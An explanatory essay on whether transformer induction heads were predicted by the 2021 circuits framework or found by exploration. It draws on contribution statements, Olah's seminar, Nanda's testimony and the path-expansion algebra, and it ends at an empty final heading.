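# Were induction heads predicted by theory or found by exploration?

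## What are induction heads, and what is in dispute about their origin?

Induction heads are small components of transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models such as GPT-3. An induction head looks for an earlier copy of the piece of text the model has just processed, attends to what followed it, and raises the probability that the same thing will follow again. If an article has mentioned James Bond once and "James" appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Bond". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gave the first description of these heads. The same paper contains a mathematical theory of how the parts of a transformer work together.

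In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads might account for most in-context learning, the tendency of a model to predict better the further it has read into a text. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. Nanda later mapped induction heads in about 40 open-source models in *Induction Mosaic*. Researchers are still refining the idea. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues distinguish heads that copy token by token from a second kind that copies meanings.

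The same document introduced both the theory and induction heads to the public, so the publication date doesn't show which came first. The researchers may have used the theory to predict that such heads should exist, or they may have found the heads while exploring models and explained them afterwards. Understanding why this difference matters requires a rough idea of how a transformer works.

### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

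A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied). The name "Ralph" with a space before it may be one token, while the same name at the start of a paragraph, with no space, splits into "R" and "alph". The model's one training task is to predict the next token from the tokens so far. It gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that sum to one.

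Inside the model, every token position has its own vector, a list of 768 numbers in most of the small models in the 2021 paper. The vector starts as a code for the token. Each layer reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back in. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, an early layer's contribution remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Different contributions can occupy different directions in the vector space without interfering. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into logits.

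A model with nothing but this would have to guess the next token from the current one alone, so the best it could learn is a table of which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head multiplies the residual stream at the current position by one matrix to get a query, and multiplies the residual stream at that position and every earlier one by a second matrix to get keys. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales it, and applies softmax to get attention weights over the positions (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024, *Formulation*, a set of course notes). A third matrix produces a value vector at each position. The head averages the values using the attention weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

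Elhage and colleagues noticed that these four matrices do two jobs. The query and key matrices matter only through their product, the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices matter only through their product, the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere. Because the two circuits are separate, what a head copies out of a token cannot depend on where it was attending from, and this leads to odd errors. If a head promotes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" by attending back to "keep" from "in" and from "at", it must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in real models.

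Most transformers alternate attention layers with layers called MLPs, which process each position separately. Elhage and colleagues had much less success understanding MLPs, so for most of the paper they left them out and trained attention-only models with one or two layers.

In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer reads a residual stream that already contains the output of the first-layer heads, so its behaviour can depend on theirs. Elhage and colleagues call this composition, and they name its varieties after the input affected. An earlier head's output goes into the later head's queries in Q-composition, its keys in K-composition, and its values in V-composition. The first two change where the later head attends, while the third changes only the information it moves. Neel Nanda, one of the paper's authors, gave an example on the podcast AXRP using the sentence "The Eiffel Tower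 is located in the city of". In his example, earlier layers have already written "a city comes next" at the final "of", and both "famous landmark in a European capital" and "is in Paris" at "Tower". A later head that has to fill in the city can use "a city comes next" in its query at "of" (Q-composition) and "famous landmark in a European capital" in its key at "Tower" (K-composition). It then moves the value "is in Paris" instead of just the word "Tower" (V-composition).

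### How two heads complete a pattern

Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* illustrates why one layer is not enough. Given the text "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor", a one-layer model can use a head that learned in training that "Doctor" goes with common surnames. The head finds "Smith" earlier in the sentence and copies it. If the name is changed to "Gigamuru", a human reader has no trouble, but the model fails because the name did not appear in its training data and it has no stored association between the name and "Doctor". It would need a way to find the word that came after "Doctor" last time, whatever that word was.

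Attention compares a query with the key at each position separately, and a token by itself contains no information about its neighbours. Two heads in successive layers overcome this limitation. The first is a previous-token head, which attends one step back at every position and writes information about the previous token into the current position. The second, the induction head itself, computes its keys from that information. This is called K-composition, and it shifts every key forward by one position.

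In the sequence A B C A, a model that has just read the second A should predict B. After the first layer, position 2 holds the token B and the mark "preceded by A", position 3 holds C and "preceded by B", and position 4 holds A and "preceded by C". At position 4, the induction head forms a query equivalent to "A". Its key matrix picks up only the marks, so the query matches only position 2. If a match scores 4 and every other position scores 0, softmax gives position 2 a weight of $e^4/(e^4+3) \approx 54.6/57.6$, or about 95%.

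Without the previous-token head, each key can encode only the token at its own position, so the query "A" matches the two As. Each A gets $e^4/(2e^4+2)$, or about 49%, of the attention.

| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Attention with the marks | Attention without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 1.7% | 49.1% |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | 94.8% | 0.9% |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | 1.7% | 0.9% |
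| 4 | A | preceded by C | 1.7% | 49.1% |

An induction head's OV circuit copies, so attending to a token raises that token's own logit. Suppose it adds 5 to the logit of a token that receives full attention, and proportionally less otherwise. With the marks in place, B gains about 4.7 and A about 0.2. Without them, the head still copies correctly but attends one position too early, so A gains 4.9, B gains almost nothing, and the head strongly promotes the wrong token.

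A score of 4 is enough only because the sequence is so short. The models in the 2021 paper could read 2,048 tokens at once, and across that many positions a token with a match score of 4 would receive less than 3% of the attention. It would need a score of about 10.6 to receive 95%. If the current token has not occurred before, there is nothing to match, and Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads then attend to a special token at the start of the text and in effect do nothing.

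The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues chose the name for this reason, by analogy with inductive reasoning, which infers that A will probably lead to B again because it did before. They also tightened the definition of an induction head to any head that does two things on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It attends to the token that came after the earlier copy of the current one, which they call prefix matching, and it raises the logit of the token it attends to. They conceded that the 2021 paper had been vaguer, and wrote that in it "we found a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together."

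That concession bears on the question of origin because "finding induction heads" can mean finding the behaviour or finding the circuit behind it. Anyone who plots attention weights can notice a head that behaves this way without a theory of composition. But describing an induction head as a head whose keys depend on a previous-token head requires the idea of K-composition, or something very like it.

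### Three accounts of the origin

According to one account, the researchers first worked out how attention heads can compose and realised that K-composition would let a model match on context, then looked inside a two-layer model and found a head that did so. The 2021 paper presents the equations for two-layer models before the heads, but this is weak evidence for the account, because authors arrange papers for readers' convenience and many papers open with a theory that their authors worked out last.

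The opposite account is that the researchers were looking through the insides of models with no particular hypothesis, saw heads behaving strangely, and later used the algebra to explain them. This resembles what the historian of science Friedrich Steinle calls exploratory experimentation, which is systematic investigation not guided by a specific theory. The researchers' own wording fits this account. Olsson and colleagues write that they "discovered" the heads, and the contribution statement in the 2021 paper credits Chris Olah, who led the project, with the discovery separately from his work on the foundations of the theory.

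Induction heads are also easy to see in a plot of attention weights. If tokens 0 to 30 of a text recur as tokens 100 to 130, an induction head attends 99 places back at every step of the second copy, which appears as a diagonal stripe. Nanda suggested on the AXRP podcast that this is partly why the heads were found before other circuits. He was guessing, as he joined Anthropic after the discovery and said he could not speak to the history.

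The remaining account is that theory and observation developed together, with researchers getting ideas about composition from strange heads and using those ideas to choose which heads to examine next. The same contribution statement also supports this account, describing the framework as the product of "ongoing conversations and empirical investigation" over the previous year. The authors add that they cannot disentangle who contributed what.

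These accounts may be about different claims, because "the theory" can mean either the general framework (the residual stream, the QK and OV circuits, and the kinds of composition) or the specific explanation of induction heads by shifted keys. The specific explanation could hardly have come before some idea of the heads, though it could still be used to predict their behaviour on new inputs. Whether theory predicted induction heads is therefore a more interesting question about the general framework. But a framework can show that such heads are possible without showing that training will produce them.

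### What it would mean to have predicted them

Philosophers of science distinguish two kinds of prediction from accommodation. A temporal prediction is a claim that someone derived from a theory before anyone knew the fact. A use-novel prediction is a claim derived from a theory that its makers did not build or adjust to fit the fact, whether or not they already knew it. Accommodation means building or adjusting a theory to fit a known fact.

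Use-novelty entered the debate because the temporal sense made too much depend on dates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives the usual example, the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers knew of its peculiarity well before Einstein explained it with general relativity, so he did not predict it in the temporal sense. Elie Zahar argued in 1973 that the fact should still count as novel because Einstein had not used it to construct his theory. Other historians disagree about what Einstein did, and a theorist who knows a fact may fit the theory to it without noticing, so use-novelty can be hard to judge. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, point out that it is usually possible to establish when a prediction was made, but much harder to establish what a theorist drew on.

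Induction heads were a temporal prediction only if someone at Anthropic derived them from the framework before anyone there had seen one. For them to be a use-novel prediction, the researchers could already have known about them, but the heads must have played no part in shaping the framework. That condition is hard to meet when the same few people were developing the framework and examining the heads in the same year. If the researchers introduced K-composition, or gave it prominence, because they wanted to explain induction heads, then the framework accommodated the heads rather than predicted them.

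None of this settles how well supported the framework is. How people first reach a claim and how good the evidence for it is are separate questions, though not everyone agrees that they are wholly separate. Douglas and Magnus imagine three scientists. One predicts a result from her theory and then confirms it. Another gathers the evidence and alters her theory to fit. The third does the same in secret and then publicly "predicts" the result she already has. Most people feel that the third has cheated, which makes sense only if a theory deserves more credit for predicting a result than for accommodating it. Others find it strange that a theory's standing should depend on what its author was thinking. John Worrall is a prominent defender of use-novelty. Even so, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014), he denies that it matters in itself whether the theory or the evidence came first.

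Two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest opposite answers to whether data support a claim less when the claim was made to fit them than when it predicted them. In Patrick Maher's example, one person sees 99 coin tosses, recites the results and guesses the hundredth. Another person predicts all hundred in advance and gets the first 99 right. Both make the same prediction for toss 100, but anyone would sooner bet with the second person, whose record suggests a reliable method. In Colin Howson's example, someone draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and concludes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion drawn. This conclusion is fitted entirely to the data, and the data support it very well.

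The claim that induction heads exist is more like Howson's urn. Anyone can feed repeated random tokens to a model and measure where its heads attend, as Nanda did across his 40 or so models, and the result is equally strong evidence however Olah first came upon the heads. The framework is more like Maher's coin-caller. If researchers used it to predict induction heads before they had any other reason to expect them, that is some reason to trust it about circuits nobody has seen yet. If they shaped it to fit the heads, it may still be correct, but the heads alone give much less reason to rely on it elsewhere.

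## What does the record show about how they were found?

No first-hand account of the first sighting of an induction head seems to be public. The indirect evidence consists of credit statements at the end of two papers, a seminar by Chris Olah, an interview with a colleague who arrived later, and passing remarks by the researchers. Olah is the most important witness because his colleagues credit him with the discovery and he drafted the 2021 paper. But he doesn't describe the moment of discovery in any of these sources, so the order of events has to be inferred from what he and his colleagues said for other purposes.

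### The statement of credit

The best source is the contribution statement at the end of the paper by Elhage and colleagues. The people who did the work wrote it to give credit accurately, within about a year of the events. Nanda said on AXRP that Olah puts a lot of thought into these statements.

Under the heading "Theoretical Framework", the authors write that Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson, Nanda and Olah developed the framework together, and give examples of each person's contributions. Elhage found evidence that some neurons clear out information that earlier layers left in the residual stream, which contributed to the idea of the stream as a communication channel. Olsson characterised dozens of neurons and attention heads. Nanda improved the group's thinking about how heads compose. Olah "developed the foundational ideas of the framework, discovered induction heads, and guided theoretical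 progress."

The heading above that sentence is more informative than the order of its items, which shouldn't be read as a chronology. The authors list all of these items as examples of contributions to the framework, so they count the discovery of induction heads among the things that helped to build the theory. Taken literally, this means the discovery was not a use-novel prediction. The authors may not have meant anything so exact. Still, Elhage's and Olsson's entries in the same list are also observations that fed into theory, and the authors could have put the discovery under the statement's separate heading for the analysis of the toy models.

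Under that other heading they write that Olah and Nanda did the analysis, that Elhage created the attention-only models used in the article, and that the work drew heavily on earlier experiments, many of them by Elhage and Olsson. Elsewhere in the statement they add that experiments on large models informed the framework, although the article's examples are all small models. So the group had been studying the insides of models for some time before Olah and Nanda ran the analysis in the paper, and very probably knew about induction heads already. The paper uses a two-layer model to demonstrate induction heads on a clean example, and it would be risky to treat that demonstration as a record of how the group first found them.

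### The tools for looking

The group had also built good tools for inspecting models. Elhage, with help from others, wrote Garcon, software that gives researchers access to the activations and parameters inside a model of any size. He and Olsson then built an internal website on top of it, where users could pull up examples from the dataset, edit a text, and see the model's activations and attention patterns. Elhage and colleagues don't show the website in the paper, but they write that it was "very important to the evolution of our thinking." Olah wrote PySvelte, which makes it easy to produce interactive visualisations from Python code.

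That is an unusual remark about a viewer in a paper full of tensor products, and it counts in favour of the exploratory account. The paper also argues that without visualisations, researchers have to rely on summary statistics, which reveal very little about something as complicated as a neural network.

Olah demonstrated this kind of inspection in the Stanford CS25 seminar *Transformer Circuits, Induction Heads, In-Context Learning*, before either paper came out. He opened an interactive viewer, entered a short self-introduction in French and then in English, and selected a single head. At "I" in the English, the head attended to "suis", the French word that follows "je". At "am", it attended to the French for "from". This pattern is visible without any equations, though Olah already knew which head to select.

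The tools gave the group many chances to come across the behaviour without deriving it first. They don't settle whether the heads were predicted or found by exploration, because a researcher can use the same viewer to check a hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues write that interfaces support rigour as well as exploration, and they don't say whether the website existed when Olah first noticed the heads.

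### What Nanda's testimony can date

In the 2023 AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, asked Nanda why induction heads were the first thing the group found. This is the closest anyone comes to asking how they were discovered, but Nanda had joined after the discovery and could only guess.

Nanda is a much better witness to what happened after he joined. When Filan said that the explanation of Q-, K- and V-composition had mystified him, Nanda was sorry to hear it, because the names were among the parts of the paper he felt he could claim some credit for. If he helped choose the names and joined after the discovery, the names came after it too. In the contribution statement, the authors also credit Nanda with greatly improving their thinking about how heads compose, so some of that thinking came after the discovery as well.

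This may not prove much, because people often have an idea for some time before they name it. Olah described K-composition in the Stanford CS25 seminar without using the term, and he could have had the same idea a year earlier without naming it. There must also have been some thinking about composition for Nanda to improve.

So Nanda's testimony counts against the version of the theory-led account in which the group first sorted composition into the paper's three kinds and then looked for a head that used K-composition. It is compatible with a looser version, in which Olah knew from the equations that later heads could build on earlier ones and watched for examples.

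### Two routes to the same heads

The seminar is the earliest of these sources. Olah said that the work was still "a month or two" from publication, perhaps longer, and that this was his first public talk about it. He named Olsson and Elhage as his main collaborators and did not mention Nanda, which fits with Nanda having arrived later. He also said that he had spent about eight years on vision models until that year and was new to interpreting language models. The framework and the discovery therefore both date from between 2021 and the seminar, so whichever came first, the other followed within months.

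The machine-made transcript of Olah's Stanford CS25 talk garbles many words, but the order of the talk is clear. He began with what he called a mystery. Within the first few hundred steps of training, language models suddenly become much better at predicting tokens late in a text relative to tokens near its beginning. One-layer attention-only models never show this change, but two-layer ones do, so he asked what a second layer makes possible. He multiplied out the layers into separate paths from input to output, then removed groups of paths to measure each group's contribution to the model's predictions. The paths through two heads in succession contributed little, and most of the contribution came from the heads in the second layer.

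Next he tested which of those heads copy, using the eigenvalues of each head's OV circuit. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches or reverses certain directions. If a head's eigenvalues are mostly positive, attending to a token tends to raise the probability of that token or similar ones. By this test, 7 of the 12 heads were copying.

At the point where a theory-led account would have Olah work out the attention patterns from the QK equation, he mentioned that option, noted that the equation was complex, and said that one could also "just try to understand what the attention patterns are doing empirically." So he gave one of the copying heads the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel and looked at where it attended. The head was idle most of the time. The name Dursley splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and when the name came up again, the head attended from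 "D" to the earlier "urs", and from "urs" to the earlier "ley". Olah named the heads and explained the mechanism only after showing this.

Elhage and colleagues take their readers to the same heads by a different route, although Olah drafted that paper too.

| | Stanford CS25 | Elhage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Opening puzzle | Why models suddenly improve during training | What composition is for in a two-layer model |
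| How the heads are singled out | Their OV circuits copy | They have high K-composition |
| Removing groups of paths | Before the heads appear, to narrow the search | After the heads, as a check |
| What reveals the behaviour | Attention patterns on Harry Potter | Attention patterns on Harry Potter |
| Explanation by shifted keys | After the behaviour | After the behaviour |

Olah can't have discovered the heads in both of these ways, and may have discovered them in neither. The informal recordings in *Transformer Circuit Videos* don't establish the chronology either. The researchers made them to share early ideas with colleagues elsewhere, and they warn that their thinking has "evolved a lot" since they began recording. The titles that the paper lists for two-layer models go from theory to the importance of the different terms to results, but this is the order of the seminar and may not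 be the order of discovery.

The rows where the two versions agree are more useful. In both versions, the algebra helps pick out some heads, somebody looks at what those heads attend to, and the explanation comes afterwards. If Olah had predicted the behaviour before seeing it, the seminar and the paper would have been natural places to say so, since a successful prediction would have been excellent publicity for a new framework. But authors sometimes leave out good stories, so the omission is only modest evidence against a prediction.

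### Why the order of a paper proves little

Scientists have long known that papers are a poor guide to how research happened. In a 1963 BBC radio talk titled "Is the scientific paper a fraud?", the British biologist Peter Medawar argued that the usual layout, with the results first and the discussion last, misrepresents how scientists think, though he didn't accuse them of faking results. Readers get the impression that a scientist collects facts with an open mind and only afterwards wonders what they mean. Medawar thought scientists start with some expectation, which determines which facts seem worth collecting, so he suggested putting the discussion first.

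Medawar complained that scientific papers present observations first and hide the hypothesis that guided them. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) does the reverse, setting out the theory of two-layer models before examining one. If it leaves anything out, that is more likely to be months of exploration than a hidden hypothesis. Medawar's conclusion therefore doesn't show that a theory must have guided this research, but his more general point still applies, that a paper's layout follows convention and not the course of the research.

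Elhage and colleagues had good reason to put the mathematics first, since a reader who hasn't met the QK circuit can't follow the explanation of an induction head. They were presenting a framework, with the heads as its most striking application, and they credit Nanda with major improvements to the draft as a piece of teaching. They also set up a small discovery for the reader's benefit. They write that the two-layer model "has a mystery for us to figure out", invite people to explore the heads in an interactive diagram, and later suggest that readers may have guessed what the heads do. But they had already coloured the heads in the diagram by what they understood them to do, and labelled some of them induction heads.

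### The remark about K-composition

One sentence in the paper appears to be about what came first, and it favours theory. After explaining how induction heads work, Elhage and colleagues check the explanation against the model's weights. If it is right, an induction head's QK circuit should match identical tokens once the previous-token head has shifted the keys, and its OV circuit should copy. The heads meet both conditions, but the authors then ask whether the check is circular, since part of it concerns the K-composition term and they "originally looked at these attention heads" because the heads had unusually high K-composition.

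If this describes the first sighting, the group already had the idea of K-composition and had turned it into a composition score, which measures how strongly a later head reads an earlier head's output. They would then have found the induction pattern by calculating the score for pairs of heads and looking at the highest-scoring pairs. That would be the best available evidence that theory led to the discovery.

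The sentence more likely describes how the authors chose heads for the published analysis. "These attention heads" are the heads of one particular model, and according to the contribution statement, a lot of experimenting came before that analysis. The worry about circularity also concerns only how the authors selected the heads they were testing, not how anyone at Anthropic first came across an induction head, perhaps in a different model. The diagram of scores, which the authors later corrected because of a software error, also sorts composition into three kinds, whose names Nanda helped to choose after the discovery. In the seminar, Olah singled the heads out because they copied, and he did not mention K-composition.

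None of this is decisive. Olah drafted the paper and knew how he had found the heads, and "originally" is an odd word for a choice made while preparing an example. He may have been calculating an earlier, unnamed version of the composition score from the start. But even if he was, that would not make the result a prediction. In answering the worry about circularity, the authors point out that a high score gave them no reason to expect the combined circuit to match identical tokens, or all of the OV circuits to copy. That answer works only if they could use the score to choose which heads to examine but not to infer what they would find.

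### The heads and the bump

In the 2022 paper's own contribution statement, Olsson and colleagues write that Olah "first discovered the 'induction bump' in a 2-layer model." The bump is a brief irregularity in the model's training loss curve, at the same point in training as the sudden improvement discussed at the start of the Stanford seminar. It appears in the loss of the whole model, so a researcher can see it without examining any attention head. In their course page *Induction* (2024), Demidov and Goswami introduce induction heads and then report that Olah first discovered "this phenomenon" in a 2-layer model. They give no source and probably mistook the sentence about the bump for one about the heads, so their page adds no evidence about how the heads were found.

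Perhaps Olah noticed the bump in training, compared models that showed it with models that didn't, and found the heads while looking for the cause. The search would then fit neither prediction nor exploration, because it would have had a definite aim, but one that came from a surprising measurement rather than from the theory of attention heads. In the Stanford CS25 seminar, he introduced the sudden improvement as a behaviour that the group had discovered and wanted to understand.

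The evidence for this attractive story is thin. Olah told the audience that he was starting with a mystery to motivate what followed, which a good lecturer does whatever the real order was. The lecture also differs from the 2022 statement, in which Olsson and colleagues wrote that he found the bump, had the idea of investigating which predictions changed most across it, and made the connection to in-context learning. In the lecture, he began with in-context learning and pointed out the bump later. The name "induction bump" doesn't show which came first either, because the group could have used it from the start if they already knew about the heads, or renamed the bump once they did.

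Elhage and Olsson presumably know how induction heads were found, but the accounts they have given deal with other things. Elhage described the heads' behaviour to Quanta Magazine (2022), saying that what they do looks "a little more like abstract reasoning". Both discussed induction heads in The Gradient's podcast episode *Catherine Olsson and Nelson Elhage* (August 2022). The published outline gives the topic about three and a half of the episode's 47 minutes, after a segment on toy transformers, but it only lists topics, so it isn't evidence for either prediction or exploration.

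It would help to know which model Olah was looking at, but the record does not settle this. Olsson and colleagues write that they discovered the heads in two-layer attention-only models "in our previous paper", and Nanda gave much the same account on AXRP. Neither statement is strong evidence, because researchers often write "we discovered" when they mean "we reported", and Nanda was repeating what he had heard. The 2021 statement is the better source, but it does not name the model, and it shows that the group was also learning from large models.

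Nobody would build a two-layer attention-only model for practical use. Elhage and colleagues left out the MLP layers because of their lack of progress with MLPs, and because they could treat attention heads more elegantly in isolation. A transformer multiplies out into a sum of readable paths only if it has no MLPs. If Olah saw his first induction head in a two-layer attention-only model, someone had already decided to leave out the MLPs, and some of the general framework was probably in place, even if it gave him no reason to expect such a head. If he first saw one in a large model, on the internal website or something like it, he may have needed no framework at all.

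## Does the mathematics of two-layer models imply induction heads?

Olah could have predicted induction heads from the equations only if the equations contain enough information to do so. Anyone can check this by working through the algebra, regardless of what he did in 2021. The answer depends on what "predict" means. The 2021 framework shows that a two-layer attention-only model can contain an induction head, and it gives a good but incomplete argument that one layer isn't enough. It doesn't show whether training will produce an induction head.

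### Multiplying out the layers

A transformer with no attention layers uses an embedding matrix $W_E$ to turn each token into a vector, and an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to turn that vector straight into logits. Its whole computation is one product:

$$T = W_U W_E$$

This product is the table of which token tends to follow which, and its contents are called bigram statistics.

Elhage and colleagues write the contribution of an attention head $h$ as $A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h$. Here $A^h$ is the grid of attention weights from every position to every earlier one, and $W_{OV}^h$ is the head's OV circuit. The symbol $\otimes$ means that the left factor mixes information across positions while the right factor transforms the vector at each position. An identity matrix, Id, on the left means that nothing moves between positions. Because a layer adds its heads' outputs to whatever was already in the residual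 stream, a one-layer model is a product of three factors:

$$T = (\text{Id} \otimes W_U)\cdot\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)\cdot(\text{Id} \otimes W_E)$$

Multiplying this out gives a sum with one term for each route from input to output, which is why the authors call it a path expansion:

$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^h W_E)$$

The bigram table remains, and each head adds one term. *explaining the transformer circuits framework by example*, a LessWrong post, gives a head's term in ordinary matrix notation as $A^h X (W_U W_{OV}^h W_E)^T$, where $X$ stands for the tokens. The attention weights $A^h$ multiply the tokens on the left, and the vocabulary-sized matrix in parentheses, transposed, multiplies them on the right.

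In a one-layer model, the score a head gives to an earlier position is an entry in the matrix $W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_E$. Apart from any preference for certain distances, the score depends only on the current token and the earlier one. Once the head attends to the earlier token, its effect on the prediction depends only on that token. The result is a link between three tokens (earlier, current and predicted), which Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram. In one of their examples, a model that has read "Israel" and later reads "K" raises the probability of "nes", because the Israeli parliament is the Knesset. They describe a one-layer model as a bigram table combined with many skip-trigrams.

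Skip-trigrams can't follow the induction rule. The rule predicts B after the text A B D C A, and C after A C D B A. The two texts contain the same tokens and end with the same one, so if position is ignored, a one-layer head gives each token the same score in both and produces the same output. Different outputs would require a score that depended on the token *before* the one being scored, and the formula has no such term.

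One-layer models can imitate induction in a special case. When the tokenizer has split a name such as "Ralph" into "R" and "alph", a head can attend from "R" back to an earlier unsplit "Ralph" and predict "alph". But this works only because the model learned in training which fragments belong to that token.

### What the second layer adds

A two-layer model has one more factor in the product, and its path expansion is:

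$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_{h \in H_1 \cup H_2} A^h \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^h W_E) + \sum_{h_2 \in H_2}\sum_{h_1 \in H_1} (A^{h_2}A^{h_1}) \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E)$$

$H_1$ and $H_2$ are the sets of heads in the two layers. With 12 heads in each, the sum has 1 bigram term, 24 terms for individual heads and 144 terms for pairs of heads. The pairs are cases of V-composition. Elhage and colleagues call each pair a virtual attention head, because it has its own attention pattern and OV circuit, both formed by multiplying those of the two real heads.

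A virtual head is badly suited to induction. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) attributes this to the causal mask, which lets a position attend only to itself and earlier positions. In the sequence A B D C A, a virtual head can step from the last A back to the first A, but its second step can't go forward to B.

The more important change is in the attention patterns, which the expansion above treats as given. A second-layer head compares the residual stream at the current position with the stream at each earlier position. Each is now the sum of a token's own embedding and the outputs of the first-layer heads. Multiplying the two sums produces four families of terms, which Elhage and colleagues write in the form $A_q \otimes A_k \otimes W$. Here $A_q$ and $A_k$ describe movement between positions on the query and key sides, and $W$ determines how the two sides combine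 into a score.

| Term in the attention score | Composition | What the head compares |
|---|---|---|
| $\text{Id} \otimes \text{Id} \otimes W$ | none | the current token and the earlier token |
| $A_q \otimes \text{Id} \otimes W$ | Q | tokens brought to the current position, and the earlier token |
| $\text{Id} \otimes A_k \otimes W$ | K | the current token, and tokens brought to the earlier position |
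| $A_q \otimes A_k \otimes W$ | Q and K | tokens brought to both positions |

Take the K-composition row. If $i$ is the current position, $j$ is an earlier one and $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, a first-layer head $k$ contributes this much to the score:

$$\sum_m A^k_{jm}\, W[t_i, t_m], \qquad W = W_E^T\, W_{QK}^h\, W_{OV}^k\, W_E$$

The sum runs over every position $m$ that head $k$ can attend to from $j$. If $k$ is a previous-token head, all its attention goes to $m = j-1$ and the sum reduces to $W[t_i, t_{j-1}]$. This is the term $\text{Id} \otimes A^{\text{prev}} \otimes W$. The score depends on the token before the position being scored, a dependence missing from the one-layer formula.

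Suppose that $W$ matches identical tokens, so that its entries are large on the diagonal and small elsewhere. When the head attends from the last A in either text, the score is then highest at position 2, the only position just after an A. If the head's OV circuit copies, the model predicts the token at position 2, which is B in one text and C in the other, so the head is an induction head.

$W$ only needs to give each token a higher score with itself than with any other token. It can't be an exact identity matrix, because it passes through a head with only 64 dimensions while the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. But if each token has a different unit vector in 64 dimensions and $W$ contains the dot products of these vectors, every token scores 1 with itself and less with every other token. Multiplying $W$ by a large number widens the gap.

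### Could someone have predicted them?

The best case for a theory-led discovery is that a researcher could have gathered all the ingredients from one-layer models. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models were copying to a significant degree, and they show another one-layer head that attends to the current or previous token. Someone who knew this and then expanded the second layer's attention scores would have found a term that combines a first-layer attention pattern with a rule for matching tokens. The previous-token pattern was an obvious candidate for the attention pattern, and a matrix that matches identical tokens, the QK equivalent of copying, was an obvious candidate for the rule. They would also have had a reason to expect a model to use this combination, since so much of the capacity of one-layer models already went to a cruder kind of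 copying.

There are also few alternatives. The causal mask makes V-composition unsuitable. Q-composition can produce induction if the residual stream contains information about position. In that case, a first-layer head finds the earlier A and brings back its position, and a second-layer head looks for the position after it. Elhage and colleagues mention that models with such information can use a second algorithm, but their own models add positional information only when computing queries and keys. So anyone who asked how one of these models might continue a repeated pattern would have arrived quite quickly at K-composition with a previous-token head.

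But they would have had to ask that question. The derivation starts with a behaviour and finds a circuit that produces it. Someone who started from the algebra alone would have had far too many possibilities to consider. With 12 heads in each layer and three kinds of composition, there are 12 × 12 × 3 = 432 possible pairwise compositions, and the algebra doesn't determine which of them a trained model will use. Elhage and colleagues reported that the only significant composition in the model they analysed was K-composition with a single first-layer head. That is at most 12 of the 432, although a later correction to their diagram added some more.

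Even 432 is an underestimate, because each composition can do many different things. For example, the first-layer head could attend to the previous verb instead of the previous token, or the matrix $W$ could match an opening bracket with a closing one.

The path expansion is an identity, so it holds for every two-layer attention-only model, including one with random weights, which almost certainly has no induction heads. The expansion therefore can't imply that a model has them. More algebra of the same kind wouldn't help, because it wouldn't add the missing information about the data and the training process.

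Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that Dong and colleagues had already derived the same path structure for the logits while studying what transformers can express. Having that structure evidently wasn't enough to make induction heads obvious. This is only a partial test of whether the mathematics implies induction heads, because K-composition appears only in the expansion of the attention scores.

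### The elegant term that hardly mattered

Elhage and colleagues write that virtual attention heads "seem theoretically very elegant." They also point out that these could be numerous, since the number of virtual heads made from two ordinary ones grows with the square of the number of layers, while the number of ordinary heads grows only in proportion to it. A virtual head could in principle do something as sophisticated as attending to the subject of the previous clause.

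Testing whether virtual heads mattered took some ingenuity. Researchers usually measure a component's importance by ablating it, which means setting its output to zero and seeing how much worse the model predicts. V-composition isn't a component that anyone can switch off in this way, because it exists only as a set of terms in the expanded equation. Elhage and colleagues got round this by running the model several times on the same text:

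1. They ran it normally and saved every attention pattern.
2. They ran it again with those patterns imposed, saved each head's output, and added zeros to the residual stream in its place. The loss on this run came from the bigram table alone, and each saved output was what the head computed from the bare token embeddings.
3. They ran it with the outputs saved in step 2 added to the stream, and saved the new outputs. The loss now reflected the bigram table and the individual heads, but no virtual heads.
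4. They repeated this with the outputs saved in step 3, which brought in the virtual heads.

The improvement from each run to the next measured how much the newly included terms contributed. Adding the virtual heads made little difference in this model, as Olah had reported in his Stanford seminar. The imposed attention patterns already contained any effects of Q- and K-composition, so the test did not measure how much those matter. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also suggests that virtual heads might be much more important in larger models.

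This result fits poorly with the theory-led account. A researcher who chose where to look by the elegance of the equations might well have started with virtual heads, and would have found very little in this model. The framework supplied the candidates and the means of testing them, but researchers still had to run the tests to learn which candidates mattered.

### Is one layer really not enough?

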